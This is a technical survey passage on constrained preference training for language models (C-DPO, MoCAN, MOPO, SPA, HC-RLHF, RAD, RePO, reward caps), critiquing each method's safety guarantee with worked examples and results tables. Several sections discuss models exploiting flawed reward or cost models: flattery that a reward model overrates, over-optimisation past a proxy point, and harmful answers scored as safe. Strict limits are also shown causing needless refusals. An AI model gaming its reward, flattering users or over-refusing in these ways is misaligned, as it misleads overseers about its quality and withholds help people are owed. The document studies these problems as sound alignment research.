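| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Spread of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
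| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |
| First Safe RLHF model | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |

This check was run on the trained model, which met the limit at λ = 0.4. But the paper's "safety guarantee" covers only the average cost. If the costs followed a bell curve with the spread shown, nearly half of this model's responses would still have a positive cost, which marks them as unsafe. The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven, because the Safe RLHF model started from Alpaca-7B instead of Llama 2.

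### Solving for the multiplier first

In C-DPO, every change to the multiplier λ requires more policy training. Huang, Li and colleagues avoid this in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) by finding λ before training begins. They also point out that C-DPO's update has no step to keep λ from falling below zero, where the combined score would reward harm.

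The limit requires a minimum improvement over the reference model. If g is a safety score, the trained model's average score must exceed the reference model's average, ḡ, by at least a margin b. This limit still makes sense when the scores come only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Such comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so ten points could be added to every response for one prompt without contradicting the data. Doing so would raise both averages equally and leave the improvement unchanged.

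For a fixed λ, the reward is r + λ · (g − ḡ − b). The highest value of the KL-penalised objective for one prompt is β log Z(x), as the proof of the best policy showed, so the dual function has a closed form:

D(λ) = β · E_x[log E_π₀[exp((r(x, y) + λ · (g(x, y) − ḡ − b)) / β)]].

The inner average is over the reference model's responses, so one batch of scored responses is enough to estimate D at any λ without training. Because D is convex, a developer can find its minimum by gradient descent. The same batch can be used for other margins.

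In the painkiller example, the reference model gives each response a third of the time and has a mean harm of 0.5, so a harm limit of 0.5 is a margin of zero. With β = 1,

D(λ) = log((e^(10 − λ/2) + e⁴ + e^(λ/2)) / 3).

This is 5.14 at λ = 8 and λ = 12, and reaches its minimum of 4.76 at λ = 10, the multiplier that the step-by-step updates approached earlier.

The second stage is one ordinary DPO run on pairs that the program labels at random using r + λg, much as C-DPO does. Huang and colleagues call this version MoCAN. A second version, PECAN, needs no reward or safety model. It first uses DPO to train one model on helpfulness pairs and another on safety pairs, then scores responses with β log(π / π₀) from each model. With one limit, PECAN takes three DPO runs, or one if the first two models already exist.

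To test MoCAN, they estimated D from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained Alpaca-7B with each of eight multipliers and measured the gain in safety on test prompts. The first margin in the table is negative, so that limit allowed safety to fall.

| λ | Predicted gain in safety | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
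| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

At λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the models were safer than predicted. The other six predictions fell within their intervals, but the strictest one was at the top of its interval, so that model probably missed its limit by about 0.2 points. The limits and the results both came from the same learned safety model, so the test shows that training reached the intended score, but human judgements of safety could still differ from that score.

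The estimate of D also depends on the sample size. With the paper's β of 0.1, one extra point on the combined score multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so the result for each prompt depends mostly on its few highest-scoring responses. A small sample may contain no response safe enough to meet a strict margin. Huang and colleagues found that strict margins produced multipliers that were too high when there were fewer than about 100 responses per prompt. They also found that about 600 prompts were enough.

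They did not check PECAN against its limit, on the grounds that it uses no safety model. GPT-4 compared responses from both versions with those of the original model. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, partly because its scores predicted human preferences less reliably than the dedicated reward and safety models did.

Even at λ = 2, MoCAN did not prevent every harmful answer. When Huang and colleagues asked the resulting model how to write a phishing email, it answered that this was illegal but then described what makes such emails look authentic.

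### Limits on win rates

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, replace scores with win rates. Let p(y) be the probability that a judge prefers response y, on the main goal, to a response from a fixed comparison policy. Let q₁(y), q₂(y) and so on be the same probabilities for the secondary goals. Their method, MOPO, maximises

E[p(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[q_k(y)] ≥ b_k for every secondary goal k,

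where τ does the job of β. A threshold of 0.6 on harmlessness means that the model should win 60% of harmlessness comparisons. This has a clear meaning without a zero point or a reward model, though it also depends on how harmless the comparison policy is.

Training works from a fixed set of pairs, labelled separately for each goal:

1. Estimate each secondary win rate from a batch of pairs, and lower the estimate to allow for sampling error.
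2. Raise λ_k if the lowered estimate is below b_k, and reduce λ_k if it is above.
3. Use the multipliers to calculate a ratio ρ(y) for each response, which is how many times more likely the new policy should make it than the reference model does.
4. Train the policy to imitate the responses in the data, so that a response with a ratio of 3 counts three times as much as one with a ratio of 1.
5. Every 500 steps, replace the reference model with an earlier copy of the policy, and set each threshold to 99.95% of the win rate that copy reached.

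The last step determines what the thresholds require. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that suitably chosen thresholds lead to a policy on the Pareto front, but finding them requires repeated comparisons among all known policies, which they consider impractical. The rule they use instead only limits how far performance on a goal can fall. The thresholds are reset 20 times in a run of 10,000 steps, so a secondary win rate could fall by about 1% in total while the policy met every threshold. A model that starts out harmful could also meet every threshold and remain harmful. A developer who wants to enforce a minimum standard would have to keep the threshold fixed.

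The published formulas also have two problems. One is that the formula for training has the opposite sign in its exponent from the derivation. To lower the estimate in step 1, the derivation takes the worst win rate across all reweightings of the data within a KL divergence of 0.15. If half the comparisons are wins and every ratio is 1, the worst case is 0.23, but the training formula gives the best case, 0.77. A threshold of 0.6 would then appear to be met when the true win rate is 0.5.

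The second problem is in step 3, where the ratio is

ρ(y) = exp((p(y) + λ₁q₁(y) + λ₂q₂(y) + …) / τ − 1).

The algorithm as printed does not make the new policy's probabilities add up to one. With the paper's τ of 0.08 and all multipliers at zero, a response that wins half its main-goal comparisons gets a ratio of about 190, whereas true ratios average 1 over the reference model's responses. The estimated win rates would far exceed any threshold between 0 and 1, and the multipliers would fall to zero. The code behind the experiments may handle both points correctly, but the printed algorithm would not enforce its limits.

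The experiments covered five models, from the small phi-1.5 to Llama-3.1-8B, on assistant and summarisation tasks. The main weighted-sum baseline was MODPO, a version of DPO for several goals. With Zephyr-7b-beta, MOPO scored 0.53 on helpfulness and 0.51 on harmlessness, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for MODPO. MOPO beat MODPO on both goals in nearly every combination of model and goals. PARM, which trains one model that takes the user's weights as an input, was a stronger baseline than MODPO and beat MOPO in some comparisons. The next table shows results for Zephyr-7b-beta with three goals.

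| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

PARM scored higher than MOPO on harmlessness for all five models in the three-goal test.

The ratio in step 3 depends on a weighted sum, p + λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …, so for a fixed reference model, maximizing a weighted sum of win rates with the right weights would give the same policy. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that methods based on a single combined reward miss much of the Pareto front, but this cannot explain MOPO's lead over MODPO. The lead may come from the moving reference model, which lets the policy drift further from its starting point.

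The paper compares trained models with their stated limits only for response length. Those limits were a minimum and maximum number of tokens, and the average length fell within the range in every case. For harmlessness and the other judged goals, the paper reports scores from separate reward models, so whether the win rates met their thresholds is unknown.

### Harmlessness before helpfulness

A different team, Huang and colleagues, developed SPA, the priority method introduced earlier. For convex problems, an algorithm can optimise goals exactly in strict priority order, because it can find the true minimum for one goal before moving to the next. Language model training is not convex and involves billions of parameters, so a developer cannot tell whether harm has reached its minimum, let alone limit the search to models that reach it.

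SPA therefore builds the priority into its training pairs, using the model's own scores. The model writes three or five responses to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness. Given these responses and their scores, it then writes an improved response and scores that too. SPA keeps the prompt only if the improved response beats all the others on both goals. It also drops prompts whose scores vary too widely or too little to be informative. Finally, SPA pairs the remaining responses in the strict order, harmlessness first, and uses a pair only if the scores differ by a minimum total, set between 2 and 4 points.

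Whole-number scores make ties in harmlessness far more likely than a trained reward model would, so helpfulness can affect the ranking. They also make the strict order equivalent to a weighted sum. Helpfulness can differ by at most 9 points, so any harmlessness weight above 9 ranks the responses in the same way. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that their procedure will never give up safety for a marginal gain in usefulness, which is true of a choice between two scored responses but not of a choice between policies. With a weight of 10, a 1% chance of losing one point of harmlessness lowers the expected weighted sum by 0.1, so a policy that takes this risk still scores higher if it raises average helpfulness by 0.2. Their proof that training reaches the best policy for this weighted sum also uses a different loss from the one in the experiments.

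Many of SPA's pairs do not involve a priority, because the improved response is better on both goals and any weighted sum with positive weights would also rank it higher. Three original responses and the improved one form six possible pairs, three of which include the improved response. The goals can conflict only in the other three.

SPA trains on the pairs with a variant of SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length, so that long answers gain no advantage. It gives a pair more weight when the two responses' total scores are further apart. This weighting sometimes weakens the priority between goals. If one response scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 6 for both, the first should be preferred. But both totals are 12, so the pair has zero weight and doesn't affect training.

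Training used only 300 prompts for each harmlessness dataset. On SafeRLHF prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 9.62 to 9.90 on harmlessness and from 5.23 to 7.14 on helpfulness. A weighted-sum baseline that favoured harmlessness 9 to 1 also reached 9.90 on harmlessness, but only 6.17 on helpfulness. The priority order can hardly explain that difference, because a 9 to 1 weighting ranks whole-number scores almost exactly as SPA does. The improved responses and the filtering are more likely causes.

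Results were more mixed when the model trained on SafeRLHF was tested on WildGuard, another set of safety prompts. Harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26, a trade-off that the priority order permits.

Despite their definition of priority alignment, Huang and colleagues neither set a safety threshold in their experiments nor report how many responses would pass one. The average scores give only a rough idea. One model averaged 9.90 out of 10 on SafeRLHF, so at most 2% of its responses could have scored 5 or lower. After training on WildGuard, the same model averaged 8.85 on that dataset, so up to 23% could have scored that low. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged only 5.19 for harmlessness on WildGuard after SPA training, up from 4.94.

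## Limits on each response and limits with stated confidence

Safe RLHF, C-DPO and MoCAN all limit average harm, so a very safe response to one prompt can offset a harmful response to another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model's responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, but the second response is unsafe.

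The same thing happened in training. Peng and colleagues picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below 0, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, did little to reduce that share, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end.

Four methods are designed to do more than keep the average cost low. From least to most strict, they limit the average cost with a stated confidence, the whole distribution of costs, the model's behaviour on each training example, and the cost of every response.

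### An average limit with a stated confidence

Developers estimate a model's average cost from samples, so a model can appear to meet its limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a statistical test on prompts set aside before training. In their method, HC-RLHF, the developer chooses a limit τ on the average cost and an acceptable probability of failure δ. After training, the model answers m held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the program computes an upper bound on the average cost:

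U = mean + t · s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t distribution. When δ is 0.1, t is about 1.28 for large samples and higher for small ones. If U is at most τ, the program returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

Suppose τ is 0, δ is 0.1 and there are only five held-out prompts, for which t is 1.53.

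| Costs of the five answers | Mean | s | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −3, −2, −2, 1 | −2 | 1.87 | −0.72 | Model returned |
| −5, −4, −3, −2, 4 | −2 | 3.54 | 0.42 | No Solution Found |

The means are equal, but the wider spread in the second row makes the true average less certain. If the costs on 500 held-out prompts followed the second row's pattern, U would be about −1.8 and the model would pass, even though a fifth of its answers would have a cost of 4. The test makes a developer more certain of the average, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones in that average.

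The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. Such a model is returned only if its true average is above τ while U is at or below τ. The true average must then be above U, which happens with probability at most δ. The t formula is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. If the costs are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without that assumption.

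The guarantee counts returning no model as a success, so a returned model may have less than a 90% chance of meeting the limit. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, the test would pass nearly 10% of them, and all of those would be over the limit.

To make a pass more likely, HC-RLHF trains against a tighter limit, mean + K · s ≤ τ. K depends on δ, the training batch size and the number of held-out prompts. The paper's settings (batches of 64, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1) would give a K of about 0.69. If the costs had a standard deviation s of 5, their mean would have to be about 3.4 below the limit τ.

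The extra term also limits how much one very safe answer can help. Lowering an answer's cost reduces the mean, but an unusually low cost also widens the spread. The published gradient implies that the combined charge is smallest for an answer whose cost is s/K below the mean, or about 1.45 standard deviations when K is 0.69. Lowering the cost further raises the charge.

Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, setting τ to 0 and δ to 0.1. Every trained model passed the test and met the limit on a large separate set of prompts. This is weak evidence about the test itself, because no trial produced a model that the test should have rejected. A method that failed 5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of no failures in 30 trials.

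They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers to Safe RLHF's by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and by 46% to 29% on harmlessness, with the rest tied. Safe RLHF might have met the same limits if it too had been trained against tighter ones, but the experiments did not test this.

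### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of the trained model's costs with that of the reference model. Its method, RAD, aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every cost level, the trained model exceeds that level no more often than the reference model does. Equivalently, if we sort equal numbers of costs from both models, each of the trained model's costs must be no higher than the reference cost in the same position.

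This would stop very safe responses from offsetting responses that are worse than anything the reference model produces. But sorting the costs discards which prompt each one belongs to. If the costs for two prompts change from −10 and 5 to 5 and −10, the distribution stays the same, but a user with the first prompt now gets an unsafe answer. The standard also depends on the reference model. In RAD's experiments, the cost model rated 45% of the reference model's responses unsafe, so a model with just as many unsafe responses could meet the standard.

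Dominance is hard to enforce directly, so RAD requires a minimum total improvement κ instead:

∫₀¹ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost that a share q of a model's responses do not exceed. The integral counts every part of the distribution that improves and ignores every part that gets worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0, while the trained model's cost is −20 half the time and 50 the other half. The total improvement is 10, enough for the paper's κ of 10, but the average cost has risen from 0 to 15.

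RAD's constraint is weaker than an average limit. If a model lowers the average cost by κ, its improvements must add up to at least κ, so it also satisfies the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not certify dominance. Their guarantee of lower risk requires that no part of the distribution gets worse, which they say is typically almost true by the end of training.

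RAD can also give some parts of the distribution more weight. With all the weight on the worst 10% of costs, RAD compares the two models' average costs within that 10%, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The table shows four of the seven weightings used to train Qwen2.5-3B in the experiments.

| Weighting | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
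|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Mostly near the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Worst 10% only | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Rising exponentially with cost rank | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The share of safe responses comes from the cost model used in training, which rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. The other two columns show GPT-4o-mini's comparisons on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts; the remaining comparisons were ties. Equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from such a weak constraint. Emphasising high costs gave the best results. The reward model rated the version trained on the worst 10% as less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the exponential version as about as helpful. The RAD and Safe RLHF runs also used different training algorithms, so the constraint may not explain all of the differences.

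### A limit for every training example

Hounie and colleagues, whose comparison of average and per-example limits appeared earlier, train on fixed examples instead of using reinforcement learning. In the safety task, each ordinary prompt also has a maximum probability of refusal, and training keeps the model close to the original on ordinary instructions. The method therefore needs prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but no cost model.

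Each limit has its own multiplier λᵢ. If example i is over its limit by vᵢ, which is negative when there is room to spare, its weight in training is

max(0, λᵢ + 2αvᵢ),

where α is a fixed constant. With α = 1 and λᵢ = 2, the weight is 3 when the example is over by 0.5, 1 when it has 0.5 to spare, and 0 when it has 1 or more to spare. An example that comfortably meets its limit therefore cannot offset another that breaks its own. Whenever an example appears in a batch, the program raises or lowers its multiplier according to vᵢ. Storing one number per example adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

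Some limits may be impossible to meet together, for example if annotators labelled one of two nearly identical prompts safe and the other unsafe. The multipliers on such examples would keep growing and could distort the model's behaviour on other prompts. The relaxed version described earlier prevents this by adding a penalty of βu² when a limit is exceeded by u. The multiplier then settles at 2βu, which is 10 when β = 10 and u = 0.5.

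The next table shows the effect of relaxation in the safety task. The win rate is measured against the original model on ordinary instructions, so 50% means as good as the original.

| Limits | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 50.0% |
| Strictest average limit | 100% | 41.2% |
| Every example | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Every example, relaxed, β = 20 | 73.0% | 46.8% |
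| Every example, relaxed, β = 10 | 49.3% | 48.4% |
| Every example, relaxed, β = 5 | 21.0% | 49.9% |

A strict enough average limit led to as many refusals as the per-example limits but lowered the win rate by about four points more. Relaxation loosened the limits on far more than a few impossible examples. With β = 5, the model refused only about a fifth of unsafe prompts. The method loosens a limit wherever the gain in the objective outweighs the penalty for loosening it, so it doesn't distinguish limits that are impossible to meet from those that can be met with a large loss in the objective.

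In the tool-calling task, a model had to answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information or say that the available tools could not do the job. Each training example set a minimum probability for the right behaviour and a maximum for the wrong ones. Hounie and colleagues measured performance with F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it chooses a behaviour with how often it chooses that behaviour when it should. With Llama-3.2-1B, an average limit gave F1 scores of 60 for asking and 87 for saying that the tools could not help. Per-example limits gave 77 and 79, and raised the average over the three correct behaviours from 75 to 79. CPO, a preference-training method with a fixed penalty, averaged slightly higher, at 80. Relaxation did not reduce performance in this task, and with a second model, xLAM-2-1b, the relaxed version had the best average of all the methods.

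### A penalty on every unsafe response

RePO, the method of Peng and colleagues, aims for a cost of at most 0 on every response the model could give. It replaces each cost C with max(0, C), so safe responses count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. In the opening example, the average cost is −2.5, but the average of max(0, C) is 2.5. The second average is zero only if the model never gives an unsafe response.

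The training problem is to find the policy that maximises the lowest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

E[R(x, y) − λ · max(0, C(x, y))] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary training on a single reward because the threshold applies to each response before averaging. In practice, safe responses in a batch contribute only their reward to the update. For unsafe responses, the program subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and divides the result by 1 + λ. After the update, the program increases λ by a small multiple of the batch's average max(0, C).

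The average of max(0, C) is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall. For the same reason, the usual theory of multipliers does not apply, because no policy can satisfy Slater's condition, which requires an average below zero. Peng and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to the strict limit when λ can grow without bound, but in training they cap λ, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. As in the painkiller example, a finite λ cannot rule out unsafe responses, so the only way to tell how close a trained model comes to the strict limit is to measure it.

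| Model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91% | 69% |

RePO was safer than Safe RLHF on both models and scored higher on helpfulness. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, though with different learning rates. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released.

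### Whether per-response limits are brittle

Pandit and colleagues apply CS-RLHF's limit to the average, arguing that a limit on every response would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Elsewhere in the paper, they call guarantees for each case essential against jailbreaks.

Their worry would be justified if training reduced only the single worst violation, since one wrongly scored response could then control the whole update. RePO instead averages the excess cost over a batch, and Hounie and colleagues give each example a separate multiplier. Their per-example limits also gave steadier results than average limits. The 96% harmless rate reported earlier had a spread of only 2 points between runs, while the strictest average limit gave 78% with a spread of 30 points.

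The argument is stronger when the cost model makes mistakes. Suppose it assigns a cost of 2 to a harmless answer about lock-picking. Under an average limit, other answers can offset that cost. RePO penalises the answer every time, so the language model learns to avoid it. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model often reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one case it marked as unsafe a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical".

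RePO's helpfulness scores did not fall, but Peng and colleagues tested it on safety datasets, which may not reveal needless refusals of ordinary requests. When Hounie and colleagues tested ordinary instructions, their strict limits lowered the win rate from 50% to 45%. This drop was smaller than the drop from an average limit strict enough to produce as many refusals.

### Dependence on the cost model and the prompts

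All these guarantees concern particular scores on particular prompts. A model can satisfy them and still be harmful if the scores are wrong or if users send different prompts.

HC-RLHF's held-out test does not catch errors in the scores, because the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the test. If training finds harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, the test will pass them too. A guarantee that the average cost is at most 0 also does not correspond to any known level of harm, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF used to fix the zero point. Their GPT-4 comparisons provide an outside check, but only on which of two models is better.

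RAD partly avoids the zero-point problem by measuring improvement over the reference model, since adding the same constant to every cost leaves the improvement unchanged. But comparisons within prompts would also allow a different constant for each prompt, and these constants could change the order when RAD sorts costs across prompts. Chittepu and colleagues answer the wider objection with the HarmBench test, which used new prompts and a different judge. In that test, the versions that emphasised high costs generally kept an advantage over Safe RLHF, though many comparisons were ties.

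Peng and colleagues say that their cost model may be biased and may be inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts, so they added GPT-4o as a judge. The share of responses judged safe from the RePO version of Alpaca-7B was 96% with the cost model and 72% with GPT-4o. Most of the prompts also changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new judge. RePO led Safe RLHF under both judges, so the ranking of the methods looks more reliable than the safety rates.

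HC-RLHF's guarantee also relies on users' prompts coming from the same distribution as the training prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful requests could become more common or that users could rephrase them to avoid detection, and leave both problems to future work. Even without new kinds of prompt, a change in the mix can break a limit on the average, as the painkiller example showed, though not a limit that every response already met.

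Even a per-response limit can fail on new kinds of prompt. Hounie and colleagues report that when they trained a Llama-7B model on Safe RLHF's data, their limits changed its behaviour on the training prompts but hardly at all on held-out ones. They then built a cleaner training set from BeaverTails, using three categories of harm and only examples labelled unanimously by at least three annotators. The successful safety results come from this second dataset, so they may not carry over to noisier labels or other kinds of harm.

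Pandit and colleagues respond to the objection with CS-RLHF's more accurate classifier, but their guarantee still depends on that classifier. A developer could instead use human judgements in a held-out test like HC-RLHF's. If people checked 300 randomly chosen responses to current prompts and found none unsafe, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of responses to such prompts were unsafe. This test would not depend on a cost model, but it would require reliable human judgements and a new sample whenever the prompts changed.

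## Rewards that stop or start counting at a threshold

A developer can also put a threshold into the reward, with no multiplier. A cap stops increases in a score from counting once the score is high enough, so the model gains nothing by pushing a flawed score further. A gate stops one score from counting until another is high enough. For example, an answer might earn credit for brevity only if it is correct.

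### How a cap changes the best policy

With a cap at τ, the reward for a response is min(r(x, y), τ). If training also has a KL penalty, the earlier formula for the best policy applies, with this capped reward. The formula multiplies the reference probability of every response at or above the cap by the same factor, so these responses stay in the proportions they had under the reference model.

Suppose a reward model overrates flattery. It scores a flattering answer 9, a good answer 5 and a poor answer 1, and the reference model writes them 1%, 49% and 50% of the time. With β = 1 and no cap, the best policy flatters 52% of the time. Capping the reward at 5 reduces this to 2%. If β is lowered to 0.1, the uncapped policy almost always flatters, while the capped one stays at 2%.

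### How a gate changes it

Let r₁ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let r₂ be 1 for an answer within a length limit and 0 otherwise. With a gate at t and a weight w on brevity, the reward is

R = r₁ + w · r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and R = r₁ otherwise.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 30% of the time when it writes at length and 10% of the time when it is brief. With w = 1 and no gate, brief answers earn 1.1 on average and long ones earn 0.3, so training favours brief answers even though 90% of them are wrong. With a gate at t = 1, brief answers earn 0.2 and long ones still earn 0.3. A developer could also make long answers earn more without a gate by setting w below 0.2, but the right weight would differ from problem to problem.

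A gate can also impose a large penalty on responses that fail it, which turns it into the per-response limit described earlier.

### When every response is on the same side

GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so a reward that is equal for the whole group provides no training signal. Under a cap of 5, responses scoring 6, 7, 8 and 9 all earn 5. The cap is meant to remove these differences, but if the response scoring 9 was better than the one scoring 6, training can no longer use that difference.

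With a gate, the same thing happens when every response fails. If 5% of responses pass, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no passing response, and the gated reward provides no training signal for those groups. A KL penalty still applies to them and pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a small shortfall from a cap count as much as a large one. If seven responses reach a cap of 5 and the eighth scores 4.9, the eighth gets a normalised score of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

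### Finding the score at which quality peaks

The natural place to cap a reward is the score at which real quality stops rising. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this score the proxy point. They looked for it with two rewards at once, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model read part of a human conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and wrote the next utterance.

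Both rewards compared that utterance with what the person in the transcript had said. METEOR, a standard measure of text similarity, scored the match in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward was 1 if a classifier put both utterances in the same category, such as "inform" or "question", and 0 otherwise.

Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other automatic metrics as a proxy for real quality. Three measured similarity to the person's wording, and three measured the variety and length of the model's text. They picked metrics that would fall when training pushed either reward too far, and say they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show how well a method handles a peak in this average, but not where human ratings would peak.

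They first trained the model on each reward alone, with no KL penalty and five runs per reward. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then pooled the runs and fitted a surface to predict the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the peaks found for each reward separately.

The peaks can move because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose quality is −(a − 4)² − (b − 2)², where a and b are the two scores. Suppose also that training on either score raises both equally. Each run then moves along the line a = b, where quality peaks at a = b = 3. The overall peak is at a = 4 and b = 2, which neither run reaches.

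### Training to reach the peak and stop

Moskovitz and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with four objectives built on the proxy points.

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Bring each reward to its proxy point by penalising the squared distance |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum while each average reward stays at or below its proxy point |
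| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model while each average reward is at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model while each average reward equals its proxy point |

The last three methods use multipliers. In μ-PPO, a multiplier falls towards zero once its reward is high enough, so the reward stops counting but may keep drifting upwards. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can turn negative, and training then lowers a score that is too high.

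The formula suggested for PPO-SAT, −(r − θ)² for a proxy point θ, rewards the wrong behavior when applied to single responses. The intent reward r is either 0 or 1, so no response can score at the proxy point of 0.48. A match gets a penalty of 0.27 and a mismatch gets a penalty of 0.23, so never matching the person's intent gives the highest reward.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO had gone past the proxy point for intent, which may explain the gap. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO also held up better than PPO, whose fixed weights suited the original length.

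All-PPO comes closest to a plain cap, and it did worse than the other two methods with multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues blame unstable training, and in one All-PPO run the multipliers and scores swung widely. The results are therefore better evidence for reaching a target while staying close to the reference model than for maximising up to a ceiling.

ξ-PPO did worse when its thresholds were 10% too low or too high. When they were too low, it improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. When they were too high, it pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Jointly estimated proxy points gave better results than separately estimated ones.

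Finding the points took ten training runs of 128,000 steps each, before the run that used them. PPO and PPO-SAT also had ten runs each for tuning their weights, so the comparison was fair in this respect. Another version used less compute by searching for the thresholds within a single run of 256,000 steps. It trained to one pair of thresholds, measured the evaluation score, and chose the next pair with the standard Nelder–Mead search procedure. This performed well, though one search settled on a peak that was not the highest. The range of achievable pairs was also small, so the starting guesses may already have been good.

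Either way, the developer needs repeated access to a trusted measure of quality, which in practice would mean paying people to rate responses during training. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will break down, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues found such a point by training past it. That was harmless with GPT-2 and small talk, but the same method would be risky if passing the point could itself cause harm.

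### Later tests of caps

The main weakness of a proxy point is that one reward score can correspond to many levels of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the constrained method with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Alpaca-7B was trained against reward models of three sizes, all smaller than the gold model and trained on its judgements. The constraint held the smaller reward model's score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. The multipliers also made training less stable.

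Their explanation is that training leads the language model to write text unlike anything the reward model has learned to judge. They also trained each reward model to predict the next token in its own training data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this prediction ruled out. When comparing responses with those of the original model, the reward model agreed with the gold model 76% of the time for supported responses and 58% for unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

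The paper's own method, BSPO, therefore assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. It reached a higher gold score than the constrained method, a KL penalty or groups of reward models at all three sizes. This suggests that whether a response resembles the reward model's training data can matter more than how high it scores. However, the gold scores again came from a model, and BSPO cannot help if the reward model is wrong about text similar to its training data.

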